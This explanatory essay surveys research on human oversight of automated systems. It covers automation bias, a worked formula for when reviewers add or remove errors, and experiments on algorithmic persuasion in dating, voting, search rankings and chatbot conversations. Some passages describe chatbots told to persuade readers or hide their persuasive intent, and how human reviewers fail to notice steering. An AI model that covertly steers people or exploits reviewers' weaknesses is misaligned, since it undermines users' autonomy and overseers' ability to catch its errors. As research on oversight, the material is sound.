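# Human-in-the-loop oversight when operators are influenced by the machine they supervise

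## What a human reviewer is supposed to add, and how the machine can take it away

In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a person must approve, change or reject a machine's output before it takes effect. A radiologist signs a scan report drafted by software, a caseworker confirms or overturns a risk score, and a shopper presses a button before an AI agent spends the money. Each is a reviewer, someone whose job is to check what the machine produced. Pilots and control-room operators have worked this way for decades, and AI has brought the practice into offices and homes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems already in use, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. Of these systems, 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. European and British law requires a human check on some automated decisions, and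 proposals for "meaningful human control" would require more than a person's formal presence.

Human review is meant to add safety by adding a second judgment. If a machine is wrong in one case out of twenty, and a person would notice four out of five of those errors, only one error per hundred cases gets past both. This holds as long as the person's judgment is independent, meaning that the machine's answer doesn't make them less likely to notice an error. A reviewer who relies on the machine's answer will tend to be wrong in the same cases as the machine, which are the only cases where review could have improved the result.

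*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, lists the belief that automation does not influence human judgment as a flawed assumption. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. When a reviewer accepts an output chiefly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the decision automated in effect and calls this "quasi-automation". Durham is weak evidence of this, since officers who check a good score carefully will also agree with it most of the time. Agreement is informative only in cases where the machine is wrong, and identifying those cases requires knowing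 the right answer, which is why so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Approving and monitoring

A human in the loop differs from a person who only monitors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, the continuing observation of what a system does, and intervening, which includes correcting an output, halting a process and passing a decision upward. When a person has to approve each output, nothing happens until they act, if only by clicking. A self-driving car, by contrast, keeps driving until its supervisor steps in, so a lapse of attention has the same effect as consent. A third kind of overseer, such as a designer who tracks a diagnostic system's error rate over weeks, can prevent future mistakes but acts too late to help the current patient.

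Gaube and colleagues also rank what oversight can achieve, from taking over when the machine fails, to detecting its errors, to performing better together than either the person or the machine could alone. An approval step relies mostly on error detection, which is reasonable only if the reviewer is equipped for it. Wagner (2025) asks which options the person has, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what liability they carry. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI systems write and test, adds that the reviewer should be able to do the task unaided. Many reviewers lack one or more of these basics, and even those who have them still make mistakes by following the machine.

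### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or trust its lack of an alert, when available evidence points the other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines it similarly and concludes that it persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The contrary evidence is essential to the definition. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot who follows a navigation instruction while the instruments visibly disagree. A pilot who followed the same instruction with no sign of trouble would not be showing automation bias.

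The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a simulated engine fire in which 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine failed to flag it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a recent case of omission in a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no warning, because they ran generic checks and never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects.

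Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students at a simulated cockpit display used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the screen.

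The participants did not think the aid was infallible. On average they estimated that it was 81% reliable at announcing events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who believed it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, so belief matters somewhat. In a follow-up with 48 single-person and 48 two-person crews, Skitka found no significant difference in omissions or in wrong directives followed, which suggests that two people watching the same aid are not independent of each other. Telling students about both kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of omissions.

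How far any of this applies to a particular workplace is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. They also point out that researchers have little access to records of real use and that few studies follow people for long. One possible remedy they mention is "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests its staff for over-reliance, but they warn that what works in one setting may not work in another.

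### Complacency, anchoring and persuasion

Several related effects can produce the same wrong approval. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias also occurs in people who have a single task, such as reading one scan or one heart trace. The two overlap, since an omission error by a busy operator fits both descriptions. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude from automation bias any error made under a workload so unreasonable that nobody could have checked, and training the reviewer would be the wrong remedy for such errors.

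Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment. A colleague's guess can have this effect as well as a machine's output, and the reviewer doesn't have to accept the answer to be influenced by it. For example, a pathologist who would have estimated the share of tumour cells at 30% might reject the machine's figure of 60% but write down 45%, halfway between the two.

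Algorithmic persuasion is a change in a person's preference or belief caused by an algorithm's statements, rankings or displays. It is explicit when the algorithm presents its output as advice and covert otherwise. A reviewer with automation bias can approve an output without coming to believe anything new about the subject, whereas a persuaded reviewer judges by a changed standard and may look carefully and find nothing to correct. Bengio and colleagues place a chatbot's influence on the opinions of people who write with it under automation bias, as a similar pattern. Persuasion is better treated separately, because telling reviewers to check more carefully does little once their standard has changed.

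Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns that human intervention can worsen a system's results when reviewers accept them blindly or reject them on principle. Researchers call the second habit algorithm aversion. It is most visible after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake, and it can persist even when the algorithm outperforms them. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious may therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong results but reject more correct ones.

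### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a reviewer fails to consult evidence that contradicts the machine's output, and strong automation bias when the reviewer knows the evidence but disregards it. Both terms apply only if the evidence was available, meaning that a person with the right expertise could recognise it as contradictory. A discrepancy on a page that nobody could reasonably have had time to open does not count.

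Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed medicines in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no software, partly because the students looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice. Their example of the strong form is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a contradicting AI figure 67 times, which improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38.

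But deferring in this way may not be a bias. A pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the software do well may have good reason to defer, and the 38 bad switches would then be mistakes made under a sensible policy. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when reliance matches the system's actual competence, regardless of the user's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, and defers to a high-risk score that he knows is based on data with few such applicants. His self-doubt does not excuse him, because he knows why the score is unreliable for this applicant.

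The loan officer example is convincing, but the pathology figures are weak evidence of overtrust. Even people whose trust in an imperfect system is perfectly calibrated will sometimes follow it and abandon a correct judgment, so the 38 bad switches must be weighed against the 29 good ones, which leaves a net loss of only nine in 560. The same paper describes a trust game that provides better evidence. Players first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

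The two forms call for different treatment. Putting the evidence where reviewers will see it should help those who have not looked at it, but may do nothing for those who have looked and sided with the machine. Some deference fits neither form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. Approval records alone would not distinguish these judges from people who trusted the tool.

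### How many errors a reviewer removes

Whether a reviewer makes decisions more accurate depends on two rates. The catch rate, c, is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the machine's own error rate is e, the share of cases still wrong after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

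The first term is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer added. To use made-up round numbers, a reviewer might check 10,000 cases and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs.

| Machine error rate | Reviewer | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 5% | Catches 80% | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| 5% | Catches 25% | 375 | 190 | 565 |
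| 1% | None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | Catches every error | 0 | 198 | 198 |

At a machine error rate of 5%, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors removes a good part of the problem, and the one who catches 25% makes things worse than no review. The point where review starts to pay follows from requiring that fewer errors remain with the reviewer than without: e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f < e. Taking e(1 − c) from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < ec, which is the same as

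c/f > (1 − e)/e

With e = 5% the right-hand side is 19, so a reviewer with f = 2% has to catch more than 38% of the machine's errors. With e = 1% it is 99, and the reviewer would have to catch more than 198%, which is impossible. In 10,000 outputs, this reviewer would wrongly override 198 of the 9,900 correct ones and could fix at most the 100 wrong ones. At this false override rate, a reviewer who catches every error breaks even when the machine's error rate is just under 2%. A useful reviewer whose false override rate stays the same therefore becomes harmful once the machine improves enough.

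Skitka's averages allow the same calculation on real people. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. The students got 5.64 of those 12 right, a catch rate of 47%, and went wrong on 4.97 of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, or 5.6% (this counts lapses as well as deliberate overrides). The ratio of the two rates is 8.3, just above the 7.3 needed to break even when the aid fails 12% of the time. The students averaged 88.67 correct responses, and obeying the aid every time would have given 88, so their own checking added less than one correct response in a hundred. Students with no aid averaged 83.68, so the aid was well worth having even though it caused new errors.

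Catch rates also depend heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, after telling them that the figures came from an AI. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of conceptual errors, which took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. At the 38% threshold in the illustration above, the same reviewer would help with typing mistakes but do net harm with conceptual errors. False overrides followed a similar pattern. On one table where it took specialist knowledge to recognise that the AI's figure was correct, only 21% of participants got it right.

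The two rates tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until they seem strong enough to act on. Anyone who acts on weaker cues will catch more errors and raise more false alarms. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI corrected more wrong figures, wrongly changed more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong. At that error rate of 57%, the break-even ratio is only 0.75, and nearly any suspicion improves accuracy. With a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and the sceptics' advantage could easily disappear.

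The same caution applies to the finding that Bengio and colleagues cite from this experiment, that people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. They also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, and accuracy was about the same (68% with the extra effort, 66% without).

The discussion so far has treated e, c and f as separate quantities, but in practice they probably depend on each other. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs minutes of checking against the harm of a missed error. The model leaves out false overrides. In one worked example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then not worth the time if the machine errs in fewer than about 0.85% of cases. Above that level, the worker misses errors in about 0.85% of all cases whatever the machine's error rate, because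 the worker spends less time checking a better machine. The catch rate is therefore 83% when the machine errs 5% of the time, but only 15% when it errs 1% of the time. This means a low catch rate can be a reasonable way to save time. It becomes over-trust when the worker underestimates the error rate. For example, a worker who thinks a machine errs 0.5% of the time will not check it at all, even if it actually errs 5% of the time. These are predictions about people rather than findings, because Lijo's own experiment used AI reviewers.

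Reviewers' skills can also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

An organisation cannot work out its reviewers' rates from the number of overrides alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes as a minimum test that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This test identifies operators who approve everything, but little else. In the illustration at 5%, the good reviewer overrides 590 outputs in 10,000 and the harmful one overrides 315, 190 of them mistakenly. To a manager who saw only the 315 overrides, the harmful reviewer would appear to be working hard. To tell the two apart, the organisation needs cases with known answers, such as seeded errors, which are wrong outputs deliberately placed among real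 cases to see whether reviewers catch them.

### What an error count leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight, but a missed tumour does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a false override, the break-even ratio falls to a tenth. At a machine error rate of 5%, the reviewer then needs to catch only 3.8% of errors instead of 38%, so the one who catches 25% is worth having. Reviewers' time counts too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss from accepting an output unchecked with the cost of a review plus the expected loss from the errors that remain after it. The better reviewer in the illustration brings errors down from 5% to 2.9% of cases, so a check that costs one euro is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 48 euros. The level of machine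 confidence at which to call in a person therefore depends on the stakes and on the reviewer.

The formula also leaves out accountability. People affected by a decision benefit from having someone who can explain it and answer for it, even if the number of errors stays the same, but only if that person could have decided otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it, and EDPS insists that the presence of a human should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system decides. A reviewer who has twenty seconds per case and no access to the file is poorly placed to prevent a mistake but can easily be blamed for it.

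Someone who loses a benefit or a job may also want to present facts missing from the file to a person who can understand them and change the outcome. This claim to be heard does not depend on c and f, and it holds even where the machine errs 1% of the time and routine review would on balance add mistakes. Meeting it does not require reviewing every case. People who ask for a review often have some reason to think the machine got their case wrong, so the error rate among their cases is probably well above average. A reviewer may therefore do some good on those cases even if reviewing all 10,000 would do harm overall.

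## Experiments on algorithms that recommend candidates and dates

Catch rates make sense only where an output can be right or wrong. A dating app suggests partners by predicting what its user will like, and often only the user checks its suggestions. If a suggestion also changes what the user likes, the user will tend to approve it, and nobody has a correct answer to compare it with.

Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested whether an algorithm can change people's preferences. In four online experiments, they showed participants photographs of invented politicians and dating candidates and tried to raise the ratings of some of them by two methods. The explicit method was a badge reading "+90% compatibility", which looked like advice from an algorithm that knew the participant's personality. The covert method showed certain faces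 several times before the rating began, with no hint that this was a recommendation. It relies on the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, liking rises most steeply over the first few encounters, and a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves of liking against exposure found that it eventually falls again.

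The covert method hid its purpose from participants, who could still see the faces. Agudo and Matute mixed the repeated photographs with others to make the repetition less obvious and less tedious, but they did not expect people to miss it. People may even need to perceive faces consciously for repetition to make them more appealing. In an experiment in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, people found faces more pleasant the more often they had seen them, but repetition did not have this effect when the experimenters kept the faces from reaching awareness.

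### The sham personality test and the four experiments

To make the fictitious algorithm credible, Agudo and Matute began every experiment with dummy personality questions and then gave all participants the same report, worded vaguely enough to fit almost anyone. Participants rated the report's accuracy at 6.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9.

In Experiment 1, 441 people recruited through Twitter looked at 32 photographs of politicians for one second each, supposedly so that the system could analyse their preferences further. They then saw eight new candidates for two seconds each and rated how willing they would be to vote for them, from 1 to 9. For 219 participants, four of the eight candidates carried the badge. The other 222 saw no badges. The researchers rotated which faces carried the badge, so differences in the faces' attractiveness could not explain a higher average rating for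 the badged candidates.

The badge raised willingness to vote by 0.56 standard deviations (d = 0.56). If the ratings were spread about as widely as in Experiment 2, where the standard deviation was about 1.4 points, this was an increase of about three-quarters of a point on the nine-point scale.

Experiment 2 tried the covert method on 218 people, also from Twitter. In the first phase, four politicians appeared four times each, among 16 others who appeared once. Participants later gave these four an average score of 4.45, compared with 4.34 for four new faces. The difference was not significant (p = .058) in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .12.

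Experiment 3 was about dating and had 280 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They rated how willing they would be to message each potential date, on a scale from a cross to a heart, with no time limit. One group saw badges, another had already seen the target faces five times each, and a third had neither. Experiment 4 covered both methods and both kinds of decision, with 400 new Prolific participants in four groups, a different set of photographs, and the two-second limit for everyone.

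| Experiment | Decision | Influence | People | t | Reported p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vote | Badge | 219 | 8.91 | < .001 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Vote | None | 222 | −0.27 | .993 | −0.02 |
| 2 | Vote | Seen 4 times | 218 | 1.58 | .058 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Date | Badge | 94 | 2.68 | .083 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Date | Seen 5 times | 90 | 3.72 | .003 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Date | None | 96 | 0.70 | .982 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Vote | Badge | 100 | 4.90 | < .001 | 0.49 |
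| 4 | Vote | Seen 5 times | 102 | 2.27 | .310 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Date | Badge | 98 | 2.80 | .097 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Date | Seen 5 times | 100 | 4.92 | < .001 | 0.41 |

Agudo and Matute conclude that people are more sensitive to explicit recommendation in political decisions and to covert influence in dating decisions. The significant results fit this conclusion, since badges influenced votes and prior exposure influenced choices of dates.

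### Whether voting and dating respond differently

Finding one effect significant and another non-significant does not show that they differ, because effects of the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. In Experiment 3, the badge and the prior exposure had the same reported effect size (d = 0.24). The t values suggest that the raw gap in ratings was about 40% larger with prior exposure, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The interaction between group and candidate, which tests whether the three groups responded differently, was not significant (p = .087).

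The claim therefore rests mainly on Experiment 4. There the three-way interaction was significant, F(1, 396) = 5.61, p = .018, meaning that the advantage of the badge over prior exposure was not the same for votes as for dates. Agudo and Matute had predicted this pattern from the earlier experiments, which counts in its favour. But the interaction combines two comparisons, and the published figures allow a rough check of each. Because the four groups were almost equal in size and the tests used the same estimate of error, the t value for the difference between two effects is roughly the difference between their t values divided by √2:

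votes: (4.90 − 2.27)/√2 ≈ 1.86, p ≈ .06

dates: (4.92 − 2.80)/√2 ≈ 1.50, p ≈ .13

The two differences in Experiment 4 are significant only when taken together, so the experiment does not establish that badges worked better than prior exposure for votes, or that prior exposure worked better than badges for dates.

The "no effect" results are also less secure than they look. A t value of 2.80 with this many participants would normally give p = .005, but the reported value is .097. The difference comes from a correction for multiple comparisons, which reduces the risk of false positives when researchers run many tests. The published values fit a correction for every possible pair of averages (15 pairs in Experiment 3 and 28 in Experiment 4). Most of those pairs, such as badged politicians against unfamiliar dates, are of no interest. Testing the claim takes only three comparisons in Experiment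 3 and four in Experiment 4. A simple correction for those (multiplying each uncorrected p value by three or four) gives a significant effect of the badge on dating in both experiments, with p at about .02. The effect of prior exposure on votes in Experiment 4 remains non-significant, at about .09.

The badge probably influences dating choices, since two separate samples showed effects of nearly the same size. The evidence that prior exposure influences votes is weaker but points the same way. Most likely, both methods influenced both decisions to some degree, and the badge influenced votes most.

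Agudo and Matute speculate that people accept an algorithm's advice on matters they consider objective, such as politics, and resist it on matters of taste. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* summarises supporting findings that people consider AI recommenders more competent for practical purposes than for pleasure, and prefer a human when a task is subjective. But in these experiments voting also meant judging a stranger's face, usually within two seconds, and it is hard to see how that was more objective than choosing whom to message.

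### Familiar names, familiar faces and recommended books

Other experiments show that covert influence can affect votes. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) tested mere exposure with names instead of faces in four pre-registered experiments. Participants paged through 40 issues of a fictional newspaper to follow five companies, and could earn a bonus by picking the best one. Each issue also carried an unrelated headline that named a politician, either Smith or Jones, and one of the two names appeared in at least 95% of these headlines. Participants then had to vote for one of the two politicians. When the news was neutral to positive, 81.8% of 88 people chose the name they had seen more often. When the news was an even mix of mildly good and bad, 63.2% of 144 people did so, as did 69.2% of 143 when the rival's name had not appeared at all.

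The effect disappeared when the news was decidedly negative. Of 89 people, 41.6% chose the frequent name, which is not distinguishable from an even split. Pfister and colleagues also used far more repetition than Agudo and Matute (at least 38 headlines, against four or five glimpses of a face), and a forced choice between two unknown names can be decided by a very slight preference. They expect the effect mainly in contests where voters know little about the candidates and have no party label to go by. Still, the results count against the idea that political choices resist covert influence in general.

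The evidence on mere exposure to faces conflicts. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022), in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, showed people faces up to seven times and then asked how much they would like each person. They found no effect in any of their four online experiments, each with 92 to 96 participants. In each experiment, the data were at least 16 times more probable if repetition made no difference than if it did. One version showed each face three, five or seven times, for a full second each time, which is close to Agudo and Matute's procedure.

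The procedures differed in ways that might matter. Participants had to sort the faces by gender as they appeared, and they filled in a questionnaire for five to ten minutes before the ratings. Chow and colleagues also suggest that some people may be reluctant to rate one stranger as more likeable than another on looks alone. A dating app invites that judgment, so prior exposure might have more effect there, but none of these experiments compared the two settings directly. Agudo and Matute found their covert effect in two samples, but both came from the same laboratory, so the effect needs replication elsewhere.

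Advice can also strongly influence choices that are a matter of taste. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a title to receive. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot told to persuade. When participants were warned beforehand and the persuading chatbot's display carried a "Sponsored" label, the share was 55.5%, not significantly lower. It fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to hide its persuasive intent.

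If matters of taste in general resisted open recommendation and yielded to hidden influence, the subtle chatbot should have been more persuasive than the one that openly argued for a book. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot that argues for a book does much more than a badge does, and a chatbot told to be subtle is still giving advice. "Explicit" and "covert" each cover techniques too different to support a general rule about which works where. In politics, too, the size of a covert effect depends on whether people encounter the influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as weeks of covert argument, which 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered.

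### Evidence from dating apps

The closest field counterpart to the compatibility badge is a test that the dating site OkCupid ran on its own users. The site shows a match percentage based on how two people have answered its questions. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014), co-founder Christian Rudder wrote that OkCupid told pairs with a real score of 30% that they were a 90% match, and told some 90% pairs that they were a 30% match. OkCupid then measured how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gives the figures.

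| Real match | Displayed as 30% | Displayed as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

A false high score raised the chance of a conversation by seven percentage points, and a false low score lowered it by four. Poorly matched pairs who believed they were well matched did about as well as well-matched pairs who believed they were poorly matched. Users also sent more first messages to people the site had labeled compatible. The scores therefore influenced people who were looking for a date, not only participants who were rating photographs.

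CNNMoney reports no margins of error for the test, so the smaller differences may be noise. Both members of a pair saw the false score, so the figures combine its influence on two people. One user objected in the comments under Rudder's post that exchanging four messages may show only that people will give a recommended match a chance, not that they liked each other more. That distinction matters little for an approval step, since the false score changed what users accepted either way.

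Apps also influence choices by deciding which profiles users see and what they learn about each person. Stanford's business school describes a field test in which researchers changed how a major American dating platform selected profiles and obtained almost 30% more matches than its standard algorithm. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines an experiment in which some users learned for free who was interested in them, which normally carried a cost. The free information led to matches between people who were less alike.

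Both results could occur without a change in anyone's tastes, because different profiles, or better information about them, are enough to produce different matches. But users can check only the profiles the app shows them, so even someone who rejects every unsuitable profile cannot choose a suitable one that the app left out.

Newer products narrow the selection further. Tinder's Chemistry feature uses AI to choose a daily recommendation, and the company presents it as relief from endless swiping, according to eWeek's *Tinder’s Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches*. Chemistry was the centrepiece of a launch event in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026), which also describes a feature that lets the AI learn a user's interests from the photographs on their phone. Tinder's chief technology officer said in September that its algorithms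 optimise only for "sparks", according to DatingNews' *Tinder changed its algorithm to favor profiles likely to lead to conversations* (2026). A user who wants something other than a conversation may therefore be approving suggestions that serve a different goal. Tinder's owner, Match Group, had 13.3 million paying users in mid-2026 according to Fortune (2026), so even a slight effect on each choice would change many choices.

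### What a user's approval can show

Agudo and Matute's participants were making choices, not auditing the algorithm, a role the same researchers studied later. Their ratings therefore don't measure how often people catch an algorithm's errors. They are not evidence of automation bias either, because participants had no information that contradicted the compatibility badge. Someone with two seconds, a photograph and an apparently accurate personality report has some reason to follow the badge. The experiments also did not test the same badge from a human matchmaker, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from trust in algorithms and how much from singling out four faces.

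The experimental setup favoured influence, because participants had no party labels, manifestos or dating profiles to consult and their choices had no consequences. Agudo and Matute reply that the lack of consequences affected all conditions equally and so cannot explain the differences between them. This supports their finding that the badge had an effect, but the effect might be smaller among people with something at stake, who might look for more information and give the badge less weight. Agudo and Matute acknowledge that their algorithm could probably not have persuaded committed partisans to switch parties. They also argue that the more sophisticated algorithms people meet every day must be far more persuasive, but this does not follow, since real voters and daters also know more about their options than these participants did.

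The experiments bear on whether human approval works as a safeguard. A reviewer of tumour scans can in principle learn from a later test that a machine misled her. No comparable test exists for a person who came to prefer a candidate because of a badge, and on reflection they will find that the candidate does suit their preferences. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them openly but without a label or warning, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. People who had used a persuading chatbot were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which titles they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

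Users may have been satisfied afterwards because the chatbot steered them between books they would have enjoyed equally, in which case the steering did them little harm. Or it may have changed their idea of what they wanted to read. Asking users whether they are happy with a recommendation cannot show which explanation is right, because they could be satisfied in either case.

General awareness of the influence is not enough either. The Chinese daters interviewed for *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating* described algorithms as active forces that subtly shaped their emotional experience, but this awareness would not let them identify which match they would otherwise have passed over.

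Researchers can detect this kind of influence across groups of people if someone assigns the recommendations at random. Salvi and colleagues could measure persuasion because people would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time by chance, and Agudo and Matute could measure it because every face was sometimes a target and sometimes a control. The test is harder on a dating platform because showing a profile to one user affects other users' chances. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) describes a trial on the platform CoupLink that varied the algorithm by geographic area to reduce this interference. Only the platform, or an auditor with access to its systems, can run such a test. An individual user sees one version of the screen and cannot know what they would have chosen from another.

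## Search results and chatbots that influence voters

A search engine ranks the information voters see about candidates, and people trust and open higher results more than lower ones. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised, double-blind experiments that tested whether a biased ranking could change how people intend to vote. The participants were 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, who stated their preferences before and after reading about the candidates on a mock search engine. All of them could open the same pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, others saw pages favouring a rival at the top, and a control group saw a mixed order.

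The biased rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. This percentage is the growth in the number of people who favour the promoted candidate. If 50 out of 100 undecided voters prefer her before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%, although only ten of the 100 changed their minds. *The search engine manipulation effect* also reports that participants showed no awareness of the bias when the researchers put a page favouring the other candidate among the top few results.

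Epstein, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017) and found a shift of 39%. Warning people about the biased ranking cut it to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues showed people with mild views on debated topics a balanced set of results in different orders, but the order did not affect how far their attitudes moved. Participants seemed to adopt whichever view was more common among the results they examined. A ranking may therefore matter mostly when it keeps people from opening pages that argue the other side.

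The more serious objection is to what Epstein has inferred from these experiments. Suppose 10% of an electorate is undecided, online and evenly split. A 20% shift would raise the favoured candidate's share of the electorate from 5% to 6% and lower the rival's from 5% to 4%, enough to overturn a margin of just under two points. Epstein goes much further in an article for ProMarket, claiming that Google has probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The experiments don't show that Google favours particular candidates in its rankings, or that the effect of a search session survives everything else voters hear before they vote, and his claim depends on both.

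### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

A chatbot can answer a voter's objections, which a ranked list of search results cannot do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Among roughly 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate.

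These conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually observe from video adverts. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effects might not carry over to real political settings, where people can ignore the chatbot or hear from the other side.

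Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of prompt raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

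The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies told the model to give as much information as possible. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both papers, reports that each fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change, so a conversation with 20 such claims would be associated with about six points. It also reports that Lin and colleagues' chatbots became much less persuasive when told not to use facts.

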